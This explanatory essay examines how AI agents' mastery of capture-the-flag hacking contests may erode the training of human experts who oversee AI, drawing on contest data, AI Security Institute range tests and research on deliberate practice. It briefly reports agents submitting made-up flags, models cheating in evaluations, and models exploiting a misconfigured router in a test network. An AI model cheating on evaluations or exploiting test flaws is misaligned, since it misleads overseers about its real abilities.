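# Keeping human experts able to oversee AI when AI solves the contests that trained them

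## What are hacking contests, and why might AI oversight depend on them?

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a computer-security competition where players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which they submit for points. DEF CON, a large hacker convention in the United States, has hosted one since 1996, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Many security specialists got their first serious practice in these contests, and some got their first job through them.

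People who test AI systems for dangerous hacking ability use much the same skills as contest players. AI agents (language models that run tools and take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one) now solve most of the challenges in the open contests.

Hacking contests used to be much smaller. In *Poster*, Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) look back on twenty years of running ENOFLAG, the Technical University of Berlin's team, and recall that the largest attack-defense contest of 2006 drew at most 25 teams. A single event now commonly draws several hundred.

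### Three formats

Most contests today are jeopardy-style, named after the quiz show. The organizers publish a set of separate puzzles, and teams solve them in any order over a day or two, earning points for each flag they submit. The usual categories are attacking running programs, analyzing compiled software, web security, cryptography and forensics. Many organizers lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it, using the number of solves to estimate difficulty, which works as long as people do the solving.

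In an attack-defense CTF, every team receives an identical copy of a machine running about eight flawed services. Each round, the organizers plant new flags in every copy. A team scores by stealing flags from the others while repairing its own services, which it must keep running, so it can't protect a flawed service by shutting it down. Because an attack has to hit every rival in every round, players write programs to launch it. The format is closer to real security work but harder on newcomers. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that a weak team can go a whole contest without one successful attack. Attack-defense was the dominant format twenty years ago, but Jeopardy has since overtaken it, probably because Jeopardy contests cost far less to run.

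King of the hill contests have no fixed flag. Teams submit an entry, such as a bot, an exploit or a patch, and each round the organizers run the entries against each other and rank them. Entries are therefore judged relative to their rivals, rather than marked right or wrong as in a jeopardy contest. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) describes a similar puzzle that Debono built for the security firm OtterSec, in which players had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams.

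### One beginner's puzzle

In a small cryptography puzzle, for example, the organizers publish a row of bytes, written as pairs of hexadecimal digits, that starts 5A 43 49 45. They tell players that they encrypted the flag by XORing it with a single secret byte.

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. It also undoes itself. If message XOR key = ciphertext, then ciphertext XOR key = message, and ciphertext XOR message = key. That last equation is the way in, because the player already has a bit of the message. Organizers usually publish the opening characters of their flags so that players can recognize one when they find it. In this contest flags begin with "p", which a computer stores as 70. The first encrypted byte is 5A, so:

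```
5A   = 0101 1010
70   = 0111 0000
XOR  = 0010 1010 = 2A
```

The key is 2A. To test it, the player XORs the next byte, 43, with 2A and gets 69, the letter "i". The same step turns 49 into "c" and 45 into "o". A readable word confirms the guess, and the player decodes the rest of the flag the same way.

The player now knows that a known piece of a message can reveal the key (a known-plaintext attack). She may also notice that a single byte has only 256 possible values, so a short program could have tried them all. She can use both ideas in later puzzles. If the next one repeats a three-byte key, she lines up three known letters instead of one. If the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, the attack recovers only the part of the key that encrypted the letters she already knew, and she can see why continuing is pointless. Much of checking other people's work depends on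 knowing where a method stops working.

Someone who pastes the puzzle into a chatbot and copies out the flag scores the same points without learning any of this, and they can tell whether an answer is right only by submitting it. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from picoCTF, the contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for schools. Some players' agents fetched made-up flags from outside sites that claimed to have the answers, and submitted them unchecked. The players then wrote to the organizers to contest their disqualification and ask them to get the sites taken down. The evidence is preliminary, a mix of logs and players' own accounts, so it doesn't show how common this was.

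### From a classroom to DEF CON

picoCTF is a common way in. It has more than a million registered users and over 14,000 classrooms. Of the 14,286 people who played the 2026 contest, 4,338 were middle or high school students. It starts gently and does not stay gentle. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2022), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, describe a puzzle from 2019 that players could solve only by chaining several memory-corruption tricks against a patched version of a standard software library. Of the 18,201 teams that solved anything that year, 13 solved everything.

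The next stage is open online events, which anyone can enter and whose results the site CTFtime combines into a world ranking. University teams take in many beginners at this stage. One such team, ENOFLAG, has met weekly since 2006 and has sometimes entered contests with more than forty people, many of them first-timers.

One player's history shows how quickly a newcomer could advance. kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is a farewell by an Australian who entered his first contest in 2021, the year he started university. He solved every challenge in that 48-hour solo event in two hours. He went on to win his country's largest contest several times, then joined an international team that placed in the top ten at leading events until the end of 2025.

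The top contests are invitation-only finals, which teams reach through qualifying rounds. The DEF CON final is traditionally an attack-defense game. LegitBS, a former organizer of the final, describes it in *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016) as a test of hacking skill that no other legal venue offers.

Employers use hacking contests to recruit. The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook have all run contests to find recruits, as Cuevas and colleagues note. The national collegiate defense competition has recruiting stations and job fairs on site, according to the *Competitions Guide for Competitors* from NIST, the US standards agency. Debono writes of OtterSec that "our team would not exist without" CTFs.

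### Five things a contest supplies

A single contest gives players practice, feedback, a ranking, a way to be selected for jobs, and the company of other players. AI may not damage all five equally, and a replacement for one may not provide any of the others.

Players say they enter hacking contests mainly to practice. *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition* (Wee, Bashir and Memon, 2016) surveyed 195 past players of CSAW, New York University's contest. Solving hard problems and sharpening skills ranked well above competing, socializing or learning about careers as reasons to take part. The players rated the usefulness of the skills they learned at an average of 4.30 on a five-point scale. *The Cybersecurity Competition Experience* (2016), by the same three researchers, surveyed 89 security workers who had once competed, and they picked out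 reverse engineering and analytic skills as useful in their jobs.

A contest's system accepts or rejects a flag at once, without a judge, but a rejection gives no hint of where the player went wrong. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) says that this unguided progress suits advanced players and is highly ineffective for beginners. Write-ups, which are players' published accounts of how they solved a puzzle, provide much of the missing guidance. A beginner who fails to solve a puzzle can read someone's write-up and then try the next puzzle. Public write-ups were already becoming scarce before AI agents were very capable. For ENOFLAG's yearly contest, Schneider and colleagues count 11 public write-ups in 2019 and five in total over the following six years. They see more sharing on closed chat servers, so the knowledge may still circulate among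 people who already have friends who compete.

Ranking shows players how good they are and gives them a goal to work toward. *The CTF scene is dead* describes a "ladder" on which beginners could watch themselves solve more challenges, place higher and get into better teams. Ranking needs scores that separate skilled people from unskilled ones. A contest has reached saturation when AI solves so much of it that the scores no longer separate them.

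Outsiders use the ranking for selection. An employer who cannot judge an exploit can still read a scoreboard, so selection is only as good as the ranking. According to kabir.au, contest results are already a weaker guide for recruiters than they were.

Company is the benefit of contests that is hardest to measure, and it is easy to undervalue. The top three picoCTF teams of 2019 worked together entirely online, and Cuevas and colleagues found that some members had not known each other beforehand. By contrast, Schneider and colleagues credit ENOFLAG's survival through several generations of students to weekly meetings, mailing lists and get-togethers. In the CSAW survey, returning players seemed to care more about socializing than newcomers did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

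### What overseers of AI do

An overseer is a person who tests, checks or approves what an AI system does and can reject it. In security, an overseer has four main tasks: writing and grading tests of dangerous abilities, judging whether a reported flaw is real and serious, reading the records of what an agent did, and approving or refusing a release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, hires for the first of these. Its *Cyber Security Researcher* advert lists duties that include designing CTF-style puzzles and mock networks, choosing what to measure, improving the automatic grading and interpreting the results. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an institute speaker explains that testers often have only a short time with a new model. They first commissioned their own CTFs and then adapted public ones, so the contest scene has supplied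 evaluators with puzzles as well as people.

Grading an AI's performance in a hacking contest often takes human judgment. Anthropic (2025) entered its model Claude in seven contests built mainly for humans. In one, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of a tool, which hurt its performance. In another, Claude never logged on to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium, and the text-drawn fish filled up the model's working memory. From the score alone, both failures would look like a lack of hacking ability. Only someone who reads the record and knows what a normal login looks like can tell that the test measured something else. It is more dangerous to make the opposite error and credit a model with ability when it may have reached the right answer by cheating. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* page for its cyber team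 lists models that cheat in evaluations among the things its staff investigate.

Judging a reported flaw means reproducing it, then working out whether an attacker could reach it and what they would gain. Cuevas and colleagues compared contest skills with the US government's catalogue of security jobs and found direct overlap in four areas: testing and evaluation, vulnerability assessment, exploitation analysis and digital forensics. These are close to the first three tasks on the list. Approving a release is different because it also involves law, money and judgment about acceptable risk, but whoever signs still has to follow the technical evidence or trust somebody who can.

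If the contests stop producing experts, who will do this?

### How firm is the link?

The link between contests and AI oversight is an inference. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the people who check AI systems ever played a CTF, or tracked how many players go on to do that work. The best direct evidence is in job adverts. Applicants for the AI Security Institute's *Cybersecurity Engineer* post need proven experience in at least one of five areas: "competing in or designing CTFs", penetration testing (authorized break-ins), building mock networks, writing automated testing tools, and hunting for flaws, whether as research or for bounties. Anthropic also lists taking part in or building CTFs among the things a strong candidate for a security research post may have done.

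Figures on how many people in the wider security profession once played in contests are poor. The CSAW survey instead measured how many players became professionals, and found that 88 of its 195 respondents, or 45%, held cybersecurity jobs. Respondents also volunteered, and Wee and colleagues suspect that people with bad memories of the contest stayed away. Asked whether contests had been a major factor in their career decisions, respondents averaged 3.59 out of 5, with finalists somewhat higher. Wee and colleagues found "barely any research" on whether contests draw students into the field.

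Contests may also find future experts more than they train them. *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants* (Bashir, Wee and colleagues, 2017) analyzed an earlier survey of 588 CSAW players and linked their career plans to confidence and an interest in investigation. People like that might well have ended up in security anyway. People also enter the profession in other ways. In the *Cybersecurity Career Pursuers Study*, a survey of working professionals, 13% came in after a cybersecurity education and 8% explored the subject on their own before someone recruited them. Former contest players could be in any of the study's groups, so these numbers set no firm upper limit on the share who came up through competitions, but it doesn't look as though most did.

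But the people who oversee AI hacking tests are a small and unusually skilled part of that profession, and they may rely on contests more than the profession as a whole does. The other routes in the job advert are not fully separate from contests either, because bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, now use CTFs to train their hunters.

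## How much of these contests can AI now solve?

AI agents can now solve nearly every puzzle in beginner and mid-level jeopardy contests, often within minutes of release. Teams' scores still vary in the hardest contests, although many of the best human teams now work with agents too. Most of the change came between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

### Where agents stood in 2025

In March 2025 the training company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade Research set AI agents against people on 20 puzzles, mostly in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the puzzles, and the best agent came 20th, according to *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026). That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one puzzle.

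Claude's results that spring were just as uneven. Anthropic entered it in picoCTF, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams. Anthropic reports that it solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a much harder contest held a few weeks later.

The boldest claims for 2025 come from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes an agent called CAI. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues write that CAI took first place at multiple events and that jeopardy contests had become "a solved game" for well-built agents. The company reported these results itself, in a paper that also promotes its model, and CAI held most of its high ranks only briefly.

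| Contest (2025) | Teams | CAI's best rank during play | CAI's final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6th | 21st (1st among AI teams) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 1st (hours 7–8) | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st |
| NeuroGrid (AI teams only) | 155 | 1st | 1st |

CAI briefly led one contest against people but never finished in the top five in any of them. Its only first-place finish was in a ranking of AI teams.

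CAI's makers attribute its low finishes to planned pauses, which is fair for some events. They ran it for only three of the 72 hours at Cyber Apocalypse and entered it in Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64. Pauses don't fully explain its result at Dragos, a contest about industrial control systems. CAI stopped scoring there after 20.3 hours because it had run out of puzzles it had a good chance of solving, and its makers didn't switch it off until hour 24. By the end of the second day, five human teams were ahead of it.

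Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 also allowed a direct comparison, because teams with and without AI faced the same challenges. Pogorelec (2026) reports the company's figures in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, so AI made much less difference there. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best humans, but one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

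### Six years of picoCTF

picoCTF has the longest record of what happened next. Kearns and colleagues compared its logs from 2021 to 2026, looking closely at the teams ranked 6 to 50. These are serious competitors a little below the very top, and the hard challenges exist largely to separate them.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by ranks 6–50 | Points between rank 1 and rank 50 | Share of ranks 6–50 finishing everything in 24 hours |
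|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The points gap is the weakest of these measures. It had already fallen from 5,150 to 1,800 by 2023, when AI could do far less of this work, so much of the early narrowing probably has other causes. The organizers also expanded the set of challenges in 2022, which makes that year's gap hard to compare with the others, and cut the contest from 14 days to 10 in 2025.

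The change in 2026 is much clearer. Every team from 6th to 50th solved every hard challenge, in a shorter contest than most earlier teams had. The median time until a team first solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from about 40 in both 2024 and 2025. That figure depends only on the fastest team for each challenge, so it isn't a good measure of the typical player. But other teams also did better, with half of the American middle and high school teams solving at least one hard challenge, up from roughly one in five the year before.

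Even so, the solve rate on hard challenges across all players was only a little above 18%, compared with 5% to 7% in earlier years. Scores below the top 50 still vary a good deal, and they may now depend on whether a player has a good AI subscription and is willing to use it, as well as on skill.

The top 50 teams in picoCTF 2026 all solved every challenge. This left them tied no matter how many points each challenge was worth, so the organizers had to rank them by when they completed their last one. One team finished in less than eight hours.

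### Was it AI?

picoCTF's logs record what each team submitted and when. They don't record what was running on a player's own laptop, so the platform cannot tell which teams used AI. Kearns and colleagues argue for AI mainly by ruling out three other explanations.

The organizers say the 2026 puzzles were as complex as earlier ones, but players solved in minutes the kinds of flaws that had once taken days. This comparison depends on the organizers' judgment of difficulty, which is informed but hard for others to check.

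The timing of the fast solves in 2026 is a good argument against leaked flags, at least of the ordinary kind. When a solution leaks, a cluster of lower-ranked teams usually submits it some time later. In 2026 the fast solves came as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges, before there were any solutions to share, and they compressed the scores of the best teams.

Their argument against stronger entrants as the explanation is less convincing. They reason that more talented players would have raised results evenly, whereas newcomers did much better and returning players climbed the rankings less often than before. But a returning player's ranking depends on how everyone else does. A wave of strong newcomers would push returning players down even if they had improved, so the pattern fits stronger entrants about as well as it fits AI.

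Better evidence comes from outside the platform. Claude alone could solve about three-quarters of the 2025 picoCTF puzzles. Players at another contest in 2026 openly described how they had won.

### Winning by speed

The contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, has easy to medium puzzles and a first prize of $1,500. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player from a security-testing firm describes the 2025 and 2026 contests. In 2025, almost half the people in the room had ChatGPT open, mostly to solve the easy puzzles, and only one team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved everything, and each puzzle was solved by at least 25 teams.

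The same player came fifth in 2025, competing alone, and estimates that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. Instead, the player bought a $100-a-month Claude plan, opened each puzzle in its own window and typed a one-line instruction to solve it. This solved almost every challenge, including attacks on compiled programs that would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier. The main exceptions were a few puzzles that required finding public information.

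It was nowhere near enough to place in the top ten. Those teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched the contest site for new puzzles, started several agents on each one and submitted the flag as soon as an agent printed it. The winner, Veria Labs, ran different models side by side, with a small, quick one for the easy puzzles and a slow, expensive one for the hard ones. Another model passed useful discoveries between the agents and restarted any that got stuck. Shapira checked the public standings, where Veria Labs ranks first of 688 teams but has the same score as 15 others. Ties go to the fastest team, so a team could improve its position by paying for more agents and faster computers.

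Players had begun to feel this at other events too. In *ritsec 2026*, an organizer's account, sylvie recalls playing a qualifier that the team DiceGang ran in early 2026. Nearly all of sylvie's friends in the scene thought nobody could place well there without letting AI do some of the solving. By the middle of the year, Debono wrote that any model from GPT-5.5 onward could solve any challenge players used to call medium-hard on the first try. His firm sponsors contests and is paying for new formats, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but the BSidesSF results are consistent with his claim.

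Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for company security teams is a rare case where some of the AI use is visible, because teams could register separate accounts for their agents. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account, as did 33 of the top 100. Fifteen teams finished every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. That increase can't all be credited to the agents, since only 46 agent accounts were active and they earned 4.6% of the points. The set of challenges, the entrants and their tools had also changed, and Hack The Box says its data can't separate these causes. The count of agent accounts also leaves out anyone who asked a chatbot and typed in the answer.

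### What still resists

Old puzzles can make agents look better than they are, because the published solutions may be in their training data. Shapira gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which solved 92.9% of a public set of 40 professional-level challenges on the first try. In CTFusion, a separate test with weaker results overall, agents solved 14.4% of an older set but only 6.3% of new challenges in live contests. The puzzles at picoCTF and BSidesSF were new, so agents can't have memorized the exact answers, though Include Security notes that easy puzzles are often small variations on old ones.

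AI has made slower progress on the harder contests. Include Security wrote in 2026 that AI could not solve most challenges on its own at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite contest, though it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography puzzles by December 2025. Experienced players told the firm that agents still struggle with the inner workings of poorly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicts the code. Agents also struggle with "guessy" puzzles, where the player has to guess what the author was thinking.

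DEF CON's qualifying round in May 2026 had an example of each sort of difficulty. The rules allowed AI as long as people led the work. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people came 28th of 686, and CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes two of the round's puzzles in detail.

The guessy challenge was a radio recording from a fictional classroom where students answer quizzes by pressing buttons on a clicker. The players correctly isolated 68 short tones, then looked for student names and answers in them, because a real clicker would have to send those. When they ran out of ideas, they told their agents to try combinations systematically. Neither the people nor the agents solved it during the contest. The signal contained no student data. Another team had worked out that each tone stood for one character, and that keeping only the lowercase letters and underscores revealed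 the flag.

The other puzzle needed both people and agents. The organizers supplied photographs of paper strips printed with network traffic. Players spent the night typing in the bytes by hand and fitting the packets together. They recovered a login exchange that was missing the administrator's session code. The code had eight characters with 16 possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations.

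A player then noticed that each packet carried a checksum, a number calculated from all of its contents so that the receiver can detect damage. The missing characters affected the checksum, so any code that gave the wrong one could be ruled out. This failed at first because the date in the missing passage was also a guess, and an error of even one second changes the checksum. Another player asked an agent to infer the date from the timestamps on the packets. With that date, 34,800 candidates remained, few enough to try them all, and one of them worked. People did the typing and came up with the main idea, while the agent worked out the date, which two people had got wrong.

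Scores still differed widely in DEF CON's August 2026 final. Blue Water won with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team. The three-day game used a programming language made of bird emoji, an invented computer architecture and the 1994 Netscape browser, and much of this material was unlike anything with a published solution. Georgia Tech's account doesn't mention AI, but the qualifier had allowed it. The wide margin is therefore evidence that teams still differ in ability, but it doesn't show that people without AI would have kept up.

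All-AI teams have done less well in finals than in open online events. At the US collegiate cyber defense final in April 2026, student teams defended a network while professionals attacked it. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents, working mostly on its own, finished seventh of 11. The comparison was a little uneven, because two of the professionals concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. They also used AI, which broke into one machine while the professional using it was at lunch.

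In July an AI entrant reached the final of Codegate, a leading South Korean contest, for the first time and placed 18th in the general division. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the winning teams owed much of their success to how they combined several AI models, so the AI entrant, working alone, was competing against people who also used AI.

### The UK's hardest test network

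Contest puzzles suit AI better than real break-ins do. Each puzzle is small and has one planted solution, and a correct flag immediately confirms that it has been solved. Include Security gave these as reasons why success in contests might not carry over to professional testing, where the tester searches a huge system for flaws that may not exist and then has to decide whether each finding matters.

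The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models on mock attacks against company networks, which are closer to the real task. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, up to Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research and has much stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

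The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login for it. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the network's most protected part. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in about five hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

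This weakens the argument that AI can only follow a path somebody has laid out for it. It doesn't weaken other parts of Include Security's argument, because the models still had a single goal and a clear sign of success. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Only automatic protection software defended the network, and one of Windows' main defenses for stored passwords was off for technical reasons.

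The test itself also had a mistake that can't be detected from the pass rate alone. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

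## How do people become experts?

People become experts through years of practice aimed at their own weaknesses, with feedback that shows them what to change. Researchers agree that nobody becomes an expert without a lot of training. They disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much training explains why some people become better than others. Most of the evidence comes from music, chess and sport, and very little from computer security.

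### Deliberate practice

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) gives the most influential account of how people become experts. It defines deliberate practice as activities specially designed to improve a person's current level of performance. The learner must concentrate and make an effort on a task that suits what she already knows, get immediate and useful feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors, chooses exercises to fix them and decides when she is ready for harder ones.

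They contrast this with play, which people do for fun, and with work, which includes competitions. Competitors have to do their best right away, so they rely on methods they already trust. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of which test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred.

By this definition, a weekend spent playing a CTF is work, but drilling the kind of puzzle a player failed to solve there is much closer to deliberate practice.

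To test their theory, Ericsson and colleagues recruited 30 student violinists in West Berlin. Professors at the music academy nominated students who might have careers as international soloists, and ten of these formed the "best" group. Ten more were good violinists from the same department, matched for age and sex. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mostly produced teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in every year since taking up the violin.

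Three groups of violinists had all started at about age eight. By age 18, the best had practiced alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice largely accounts for differences in performance, even among the elite, and that innate talent plays little direct part.

Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* popularized the idea that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, argue that no single number applies, and that 25,000 hours would be a better estimate for winning an international piano competition.

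### Why experience is not enough

Ericsson and colleagues collect older studies showing that experience doesn't automatically produce skill, and that people who have done a job for ten years are often not close to their limit. Typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their output by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once their employer paid a bonus for it. Telegraph operators stayed at the same Morse code speed for long periods, then improved when a promotion depended on it. Experienced software users tend to stick to a few commands they know and never learn the faster ones.

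People can also put effort into the wrong method. In one memory experiment, a volunteer who only repeated strings of digits to himself barely improved. Another worked out a system for storing and retrieving them, and his score rose more than tenfold.

Ericsson and Harwell describe older professional pianists who had practiced alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but played no better on the test pieces. Much of the older pianists' later practice only maintained what they could already do. Their practice over the last ten years predicted their performance better than their lifetime total did, so an expert who stops practicing can't rely on earlier practice for long.

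### What "variance explained" means

Critics of this theory ask how much of the variance in performance is explained by practice. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose two players practice five hours a week and score 40 and 60 on a test, while two others practice ten hours and score 50 and 70. The average score is 55, and the squares of the four players' distances from it add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500.

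If we predict each score from practice hours alone, the best guess is 50 for the five-hour players and 60 for the ten-hour players. Every guess is off by 10, so the squared errors add up to 400. That is 100 less than the original 500, so practice explains 20% of the variance. The correlation between hours and scores is about 0.45, and squaring it gives the same 20%.

Suppose also that nobody can score anything without practice. All four players then owe their entire score to practice, even though it explains only 20% of the differences between their scores. If a fifth person who has never practiced joins and scores 0, the share explained by the best-fitting straight line rises to about 71%, even though practice works just as it did before.

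Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, who are critics of Ericsson's theory, make the same distinction in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020). They accept that a person needs training to improve and that the gains can be massive, but they doubt whether differences in training explain the differences between people. Studies of rated chess players leave out nearly everyone who never practiced, so if practice explains only a small share of the differences in skill among those players, that doesn't mean a beginner can skip it.

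### How much does practice explain?

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled 88 studies that compared people's accumulated practice with their performance. They later made small corrections to some of their figures.

| Domain | People studied | Variance explained, as first published | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
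| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions looks the most relevant to security work but is the least reliable. It rests on seven results from 321 people, in jobs as different as programming, flying military aircraft, refereeing soccer and selling insurance. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in such jobs.

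They also found that practice explained more of the variance in performance when the task was more predictable. It explained 24% in activities like running, 12% in activities like fencing and 4% in activities like handling an in-flight emergency. Practice also explained 20% of the variance when people recalled their hours in an interview, but only 5% when they or a computer kept a log. People's memories may therefore have inflated the link between practice and performance, although the studies that used logs could have differed in other ways.

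Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study. By age 18, the best violinists had practiced an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones 9,844 and the less accomplished 4,558. As in the original study, the less accomplished group had practiced much less than the others, but the best had not practiced more than the good. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original.

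Both studies were small, and recruiting 39 violinists took four years. The Cleveland students had entered many more competitions than the Berlin students, so they may have been a stronger group overall. Practice may do more to get someone into a good conservatory than to separate the students already there.

### What counts as deliberate practice?

Ericsson's main reply was that the critics had measured the wrong thing. Ericsson and Harwell reserve "deliberate practice" for individual training under a teacher who sets goals and exercises. They call similar focused work without a teacher "purposeful practice". Simply taking part in an activity, such as playing games with friends, is "naive practice". Many of the 88 studies mixed these types or counted hours in lectures.

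Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that fitted their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, which left 14 of the original 157. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance. Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are, so they then corrected for measurement error. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for people's estimates of their practice and 0.8 for performance scores, divided 29% by 0.6 × 0.8, and got 61%.

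Much of that increase depends on the first assumption. Hambrick and colleagues used 0.8 for practice estimates in an earlier analysis, and with that number the result would be about 46%.

Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice. He required a teacher in some papers but let performers design their own practice in others. In an earlier commentary, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice. The objection is serious because a theory is hard to test if its author can rule out unwelcome results afterwards.

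The data also give little support to the idea that a teacher is essential. In Ericsson and Harwell's own reanalysis, practice with a teacher correlated with performance at 0.56 and practice without one at 0.51, a difference that was not significant. The Cleveland violinists rated practice alone as slightly more useful than teacher-designed exercises. This is encouraging for hacking, which many people learn without a regular teacher.

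Still, Ericsson was probably right that the kind of practice matters. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) studied 178 chess players and found evidence that practice predicts skill better when it is good and tailored to the individual. The largest study, *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026), uses time-stamped records from 44,213 Chess.com players rather than relying on memory. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice were substantially more efficient for learning. Players chose their own activities, so part of this gap may exist because keener players chose to study.

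None of the results that passed Ericsson and Harwell's test came from the professions, so neither side has good evidence about how well practice explains performance in a job like security testing.

### What chess players learn

Chess research gives a better idea of what people learn from this practice. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

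Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where a beginner saw separate pieces, and that his memory was no better in general. In later experiments, masters still had a small advantage in recalling randomly placed pieces, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master knows roughly as many patterns as an adult knows words in their native language. They observed that nobody had become a grandmaster with much less than a decade of intense preparation. Someone reading an AI agent's work may depend on a similar store of patterns.

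The amount of practice people need to become experts varies widely. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 players in Argentina, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The fastest to reach master level had taken 3,016 hours of practice and the slowest 23,608. For solitary practice alone, the range was 1,612 to 14,196 hours.

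Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially without trying to improve. That could explain part of the spread, but starting age may matter too. Burgoyne and colleagues (2019) found that players who started serious chess younger reached higher peak ratings, even after accounting for experience. Even the fastest player needed thousands of hours, so experts probably can't be trained quickly.

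Studying seems to do more for a chess player than competing does. Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005), in *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, asked two large groups of tournament players how they had spent their time. Studying alone, playing tournaments and taking lessons were all associated with higher ratings. But grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours seriously studying alone during their first decade, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. When Burgoyne and colleagues reanalyzed the data for 377 of these players, tournament play did not help predict current ratings once they had accounted for study and lessons.

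In the Argentine survey, by contrast, group practice, including competitive games, mattered more than individual practice. Both surveys rely on memory and correlations, and neither can show how much people would have studied without tournaments to prepare for.

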